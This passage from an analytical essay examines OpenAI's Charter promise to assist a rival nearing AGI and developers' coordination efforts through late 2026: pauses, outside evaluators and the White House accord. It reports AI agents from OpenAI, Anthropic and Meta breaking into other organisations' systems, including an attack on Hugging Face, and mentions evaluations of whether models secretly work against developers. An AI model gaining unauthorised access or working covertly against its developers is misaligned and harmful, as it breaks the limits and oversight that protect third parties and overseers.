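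That board now has more to lose. The nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the old company, plus a right to all profits above the cap. It received 26% of the new one, worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Those figures value the company at $500 billion, so if it issued no new shares, its value would have to reach $5 trillion. A company that had stopped competing would be unlikely to reach that value. Not For Private Gain warned that this reward could bias the nonprofit towards speed. In the race model, OpenAI's promise is believable only if OpenAI would lose something by breaking it, but these terms increase what the nonprofit would lose if OpenAI kept it.

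Shareholders also have some power to resist. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. A determined board could probably survive such a challenge, particularly because the nonprofit alone appoints the replacements.

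The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the agreement, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards before some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair business practice laws, so it may not clarify what the Charter requires. Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, didn't clarify it either. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

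### The principles of April 2026

In April 2026 Altman published "Our principles", which has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) treated the document as a replacement for the Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

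The omission is real, but OpenAI didn't delete the clause. OpenAI's Charter page still carried it word for word on 24 June 2026, and it was still there in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This doesn't show that OpenAI still stands by the clause, since it had agreed with two states to publish the Charter and might have kept the page up only for that reason.

OpenAI now has two sets of principles. It told California that the Charter describes the principles it will use, but in June 2026 it wrote in its public policy agenda that the new "five core principles" guide its work. It is unclear which document prevails where the two differ. In the new document, OpenAI pledges to be open about when and how its operating principles change, so quietly abandoning the clause would break that pledge.

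In the new principles, Altman expects that OpenAI may at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the assist clause in one respect, because no rival has to be ahead or pass a test of its values. It could therefore apply when several laboratories are level, which is where the clause is most ambiguous. But it is only an expectation, and OpenAI would keep competing throughout. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that in the last principle, adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course.

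Altman returned to the subject of mergers in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), one proposal was for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to combine into a single organisation. In another, one company would build self-improving AI first and use the proceeds to destroy everyone else's AI chips. The idea behind the assist clause was evidently still being discussed, although describing a merger to staff doesn't mean that Altman supported one.

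On 30 November OpenAI, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards. It says that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The Charter also opposes undue concentration of power, but it treats competition late in AGI development as a danger. The two positions are compatible if competition is good until shortly before AGI and bad from then on. OpenAI would then have to say when that point comes, and Altman has suggested that it could be very soon.

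As of September, Not For Private Gain found "little public indication" of how OpenAI regarded the clause. The coalition asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, due that autumn, to confirm that it remained committed to the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it. The request is modest, given that case-by-case agreements with a competitor would take months to negotiate and that OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. People who buy those shares also have an interest in whether the company may one day stop competing.

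### Whether the trigger has been met

Some critics think OpenAI should already be stepping aside. In *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, skandium argues that OpenAI should surrender the race to Anthropic because Anthropic is the value-aligned, safety-conscious project that the Charter describes. The Charter's clause has several conditions, and the evidence that they have been met is much better for some than for others.

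The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success in building AGI within two years. Altman said in an interview cited by Not For Private Gain that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right and Anthropic is no more than a year behind, Anthropic would succeed by the end of 2027, well within the two years. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

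Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing close to AGI, so their forecasts deserve less weight. The Charter measures AGI by economically valuable work, whereas OpenAI's 2023 post defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". A system could excel at mathematics and still be unable to run a warehouse or manage a hospital ward. Altman's phrase "would call AGI" also leaves the standard to him. This condition is plausibly met only if one gives the companies' own predictions considerable weight.

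The critics also need a reason to believe that Anthropic in particular is ahead of OpenAI, and Altman's forecast weakens their case. If the forecast is correct, OpenAI will build AGI first or at about the same time as Anthropic, and a rival that finishes second hasn't come close "before we do". If it is wrong, the critics lose their best evidence that AGI is near. Desmarais reports that investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI, but a valuation reflects expected profits and is weak evidence of who will build AGI first.

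The critics could reply that the clause was meant to prevent close races, such as one between two equal laboratories. This is a good argument from the clause's purpose. But the wording commits OpenAI to help a project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and the company can reasonably say that no project has clearly done so.

On paper, Anthropic easily meets the condition of shared values. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes its certificate of incorporation, which commits it to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". She also quotes a similar statement from Google DeepMind and notes that all the leading companies claim to benefit humanity. If mission statements were enough, OpenAI would be obliged to help both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two competitors that are also racing each other.

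A company's conduct is better evidence of its values than its statements are. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agents to stop using its assistant, Claude. Accepting such a penalty suggests that Anthropic's stated values influence what it does. But OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February, so the two companies evidently disagree about what the public interest requires. OpenAI is the party that judges whether a rival is value-aligned, and it could cite the refusal as evidence that Anthropic puts its own judgement above that of an elected government.

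**Attention to safety.** skandium points to Anthropic's safety-focused culture and to Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles. Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from general release. Not For Private Gain, however, notes that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being accidentally left in an environment that wasn't properly isolated. The coalition considers OpenAI's incident, in which about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, arguably the most serious in scope.

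Anthropic's lapse is evidence of poor precautions, but the Charter requires only that a rival be "safety-conscious". OpenAI's record affects how much the world would gain if OpenAI stepped aside, since humanity benefits more when the less careful of two competitors withdraws, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic meets the Charter's condition.

The conditions on values and safety are arguably met and the two-year forecast is at least plausible, but the critics haven't shown that Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI therefore isn't clearly breaking its promise by continuing to compete. It has less excuse for not explaining how it would recognise when to stop, because its chief executive believes that AGI may be weeks away, and because only OpenAI can compare its unreleased systems with what it knows of its rivals' systems.

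Paul Christiano is now one of the people who would make that comparison. He joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, eight years after working at OpenAI on ways to make such sacrifices less necessary. He and Kolter are the nonprofit's only directors who don't also sit on the board of the company that would have to stop competing.

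## Coordination among developers since 2019

OpenAI's assist clause could make other developers more careful only if they believed OpenAI would honor it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield took up the more general problem of when AI companies can rely on one another. They begin with the ordinary incentives companies have to make safe products. Customers pay more for safe products, accidents damage a company's reputation, victims sue, and regulators impose fines. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that these pressures make selling an unsafe drug expensive.

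### Why markets may provide too little safety

Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex neural network, so they can't pay less for a dangerous one. The developer may not be able to judge it either. Regulators face the same problem, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Many of the people an AI system harms, such as a defendant whose bail depends on a biased program, are not its customers.

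A company also cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. If it cares only about profit, it won't spend more than that to remove the danger.

Very fast progress would weaken the pressures further. A company whose system was years ahead of any other could profit from it long before customers or courts responded. Askell and colleagues call the evidence for such a leap speculative. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore describe their analysis as covering the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. Unlike the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, their analysis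 doesn't require the race to end, because companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead might still cut corners on safety.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

In the 2019 paper, a company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and "defects" if it doesn't. This requires much less than the assist clause, because a cooperating company can still compete as hard as it likes in other ways. There is also less reason for antitrust law to forbid it. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from cooperating at their customers' expense, for instance by avoiding a price war, but a race to the bottom on safety hurts the public as well as the companies.

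Let *a* be a company's payoff if it and its rival both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

When cooperation is the better reply to cooperation (*a* > *c*) and defection the better reply to defection (*d* > *b*), this rearranges to

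*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)].

The right-hand side of the inequality is the minimum trust a company needs. Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality. One is trust itself, *p*, and the other four change that minimum. The payoffs below are invented.

| Change | Factor | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 10, 0, 8, 4 | 67% |
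| Mutual cooperation is worth more | Shared upside | 12, 0, 8, 4 | 50% |
| Cooperating alone costs less | Low exposure | 10, 2, 8, 4 | 50% |
| Defecting alone gains less | Low advantage | 10, 0, 6, 4 | 50% |
| Mutual defection is worse | Shared downside | 10, 0, 8, 2 | 50% |

A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to cooperate should defect at the starting point but cooperate after any one of the four changes in the table. A visible accident might cause the change in the last row by convincing companies that a careless race would be worse for all of them than they had thought.

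Repeated interaction also helps companies coordinate, because each can later reward others for being careful or punish them for being careless. This helps less if AI improves so fast that the race is effectively over after one round.

Four of Dafoe's six conditions for international cooperation closely resemble these five factors. The other two, agreement on what counts as compliance and easy verification, are not among them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their model, which assumes that each company knows exactly what the other has done. They do recommend opening AI development to appropriate oversight, along with correcting false beliefs about AI, joint research, and rewards for meeting ethical and safety standards.

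They also compare two American schemes in which an industry regulated itself. Experts generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This is probably because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and punish offenders.

### Letters, a forum and safety plans

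The table classifies the main attempts at coordination since 2023. An attempt is unilateral if one developer acts alone, parallel if several make similar changes separately, and joint if they act under a shared text or organization.

| Date | Attempt | Form | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a pause | Joint appeal | None, since no leading developer paused |
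| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Joint | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Joint text, separate plans | No common inspector |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Unilateral | None needed, as the change is public |
| July 2026 | Staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Joint appeal by employees | None, since it bound no company |
| August–September 2026 | Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unilateral | The companies' own statements |
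| September 2026 | Promises to embed outside evaluators | Parallel | Partial, from October |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Joint, voluntary | Promised |
| September 2026 | US–China incident hotline | Joint, between governments | It sets no limits to verify |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Unilateral | Anthropic's own statement |

In the 2023 letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose one if that failed. Musk signed, but no leading developer stopped. A company that paused first would have had no assurance that others would follow, which is the exposure problem described in the 2019 paper.

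Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023, he says, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so developers could have learned little about alignment from them in the extra time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is reasonable if a pause is only for technical research. But Dafoe had warned that states would need to build institutions before a crisis, and governments and companies could have spent six months working out how to verify a later pause, however weak the models were.

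Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research, share good practices and talk to governments. It is narrower than the Partnership on AI because it concentrates on the most capable models. Like the Partnership, it lets members cooperate on safety without slowing their AI development.

The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Each company promised to publish a plan stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But each company chose its own level. In a statement on the Paris summit the following February, Anthropic welcomed the commitments and argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

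In February 2026 Anthropic revised its own safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom had predicted in 2017 that developers with small leads would lose the option of pausing. Anthropic's change is a clear case of a safety-minded company giving up a commitment because its rivals had not made the same one.

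### The proposals of September 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". That month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. The companies made these pauses without an agreement, each responding mainly to failures of its own systems.

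Dario Amodei took up the phrase from the letter in an essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could outpace people's ability to control the results. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei wrote that the limits on pace would need help from governments, partly because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

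Amodei wanted the evaluators in place first so that later promises could be verified. This order is better than the one in the Seoul commitments, where companies promised restraint without settling who would check. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also urged companies to set standards together without waiting for legislation.

Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the essay in three words, but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed,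 suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed only to admitting evaluators, which did not require any company to slow down.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and according to a CNBC report, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and intends to leave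 the companies to themselves. This makes the accord more like Responsible Care than the nuclear institute. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may supply some of the threat that the accord lacks, but only for conduct that a court finds unlawful.

The American and Chinese governments also agreed that month to hold talks on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrain either side's development. Amodei supports both cooperating with China and restricting the chips it can buy. Alberto quotes a reply in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

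### Whether the companies let evaluators in

By 15 October Anthropic had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs permission to publish.

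The negotiations had been difficult. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies dispute parts of that account. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and one measure under discussion would have barred anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Christiano had identified the same obstacle to verification in 2018. An independent evaluator reduces the problem because a rival learns the conclusion without seeing the evidence, but the rival must then trust an evaluator chosen by the company under examination.

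OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Each group gets the access its assessment needs.

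NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because it was voluntary, and he considered the partners credible. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise, and noted that OpenAI cited the White House accord rather than that promise.

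The difference between the two kinds of access could be important because someone who moves around a company like an employee may notice a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas an assessor with a defined task mostly finds the kinds of problems the task covers. OpenAI answers that its assessors will see source code, training data and unfinished models, and can uncover failures the company had not anticipated. That is plausible within each assessment, but it won't help with a danger that none of them covers.

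Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation, and it is unclear from the public evidence who is right. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

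Even good access may not change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo joined OpenAI's programme, warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Such claims would help people agree on what counts as compliance, a condition that Dafoe thought AI met badly. Evaluators also still lacked a viable business model, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. An evaluator that relies on the companies for its income has a reason not to offend them.

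### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Amodei published a sequel to his essay. He disclosed in it that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

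Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it gave up nearly half its lead. The pause in releases held Anthropic back less than it might seem, because it had released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points this out. Google did not wait and released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay and a weak source.

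Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones, though safety work may continue. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait about 66%, and a 90-day wait about 99%. The company could still use its older models, so research would slow by less than these percentages. The gap between 14 and 60 days is a fair measure of how much longer Anthropic would agree to wait if every developer had to do the same.

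*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the waiting period among five proposals for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and general measures to pace development. In the 2019 paper's terms, a legally required waiting period would lower a company's exposure, because its American competitors would have to wait too, and fines would reduce the advantage of defecting. Amodei also describes a voluntary mechanism, the "race to the top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Avin had similarly argued in 2017 that scarce researchers could hold their employers to good behaviour.

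The proposals have critics on several sides. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic leads the race to the top by also racing to build superintelligence, and so draws others into both races. He doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI start-up, by contrast feared that the largest companies would write rules that shut out smaller ones, and that nobody would control the officials who enforced them.

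### Dafoe's six conditions in late 2026

Dafoe's conditions were about states, but the table also applies them to companies, because companies have made most of the attempts so far. The assessments are judgements based on the events above.

| Cooperation is more likely when | 2018 | Since then | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The parties see a strong shared interest and little to gain from acting alone | Possibly better than other fields | Improved among companies, less so among governments | The heads of four leading developers supported a slower pace, but Trump rejected a slowdown |
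| 2. They otherwise trust each other | Possibly better | Worse between states | American limits on chip exports and China's hostile response, with the hotline as a small gain |
| 3. They agree on what compliance consists of | Worse | Slightly improved | Companies accept outside evaluation in principle, but differ over access and have no common measure of pace |
| 4. Anyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Worse | Improved within two companies | METR's staff at Anthropic and the narrower programme at OpenAI |
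| 5. A party loses little if another breaks the agreement | Worse | Worse still | Leads of a few months, and AI that speeds up AI research |
| 6. The parties have little other incentive to break it | Worse | Probably worse | Larger commercial rewards, partly offset by the threat of lawsuits |

Condition 4 has improved the most. In 2018 no leading developer let outsiders work inside it with the right to publish their findings. The improvement is not yet international, and Amodei treats verification as a serious obstacle to agreements with authoritarian states.

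The change in condition 5 could cancel some of that benefit. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If several developers agreed to give up that help and one secretly kept it, that developer would gain roughly three months on the others every three months, enough to erase a typical lead before an evaluator had finished a report. Faster verification is therefore more valuable than it was in 2018, and slow, thorough audits are less useful.

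The entry for condition 1 is the least certain. Executives' endorsements show that they believe everyone would gain from a slower pace, but they can sincerely believe this and still expect to do best by moving fast themselves.

### Competition or visible danger

People who think competition defeated the early hopes can point to a consistent pattern. Nobody joined the 2023 pause. The Forum and the Seoul commitments left the pace of development to each company, and Anthropic dropped its pledge when it lacked a sufficient lead. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's evaluators got less access than Altman had promised two months earlier, and the only joint text the developers signed is voluntary.

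This account doesn't easily explain Anthropic's delay in November. The company had just sold shares to the public, yet it gave up six weeks in a close race when no competitor had agreed to do the same. Outsiders can't rule out that it wanted good publicity or that the model wasn't ready. But those possibilities don't explain as easily why Anthropic gave METR the right to publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic had first sought tighter control, and competition explains that better than it explains why the company gave way.

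According to the rival account, coordination became possible once incidents made the danger visible. The best evidence for this is the timing. Within about ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, several rival executives had endorsed a slower pace, and six companies had promised outside evaluation. OpenAI's research records also support this account. Between January and September, the number of working weeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that growth picked up significantly after the company responded to the incident. The figure comes from OpenAI and measures effort rather than results, but it is better evidence of changed behavior than the executives' endorsements.

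Visible danger explains less well who changed and who did not. Trump and Zuckerberg knew about the same incidents and drew different conclusions. The Seoul commitments, which contain a stronger promise of restraint than the 2026 accord's pledge on evaluators, came two years before the attack. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was the acceleration of AI research, and he says no incident or credible concern about one caused the November delay. Altman's promise weakened in practice while the incidents were still in the news.

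Most of what companies did after the incidents was unilateral or parallel rather than coordinated, and a company can pause to repair its own systems without expecting others to pause. The strongest example of coordination involves evaluators, where Altman promised within days to match Anthropic and OpenAI then partly did so. The incidents seem to have mattered more than competition there. Competition still explains most of what the companies did about pace, since only Anthropic reported delaying a model's initial training to make it safer, and it chose a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants the law to require.
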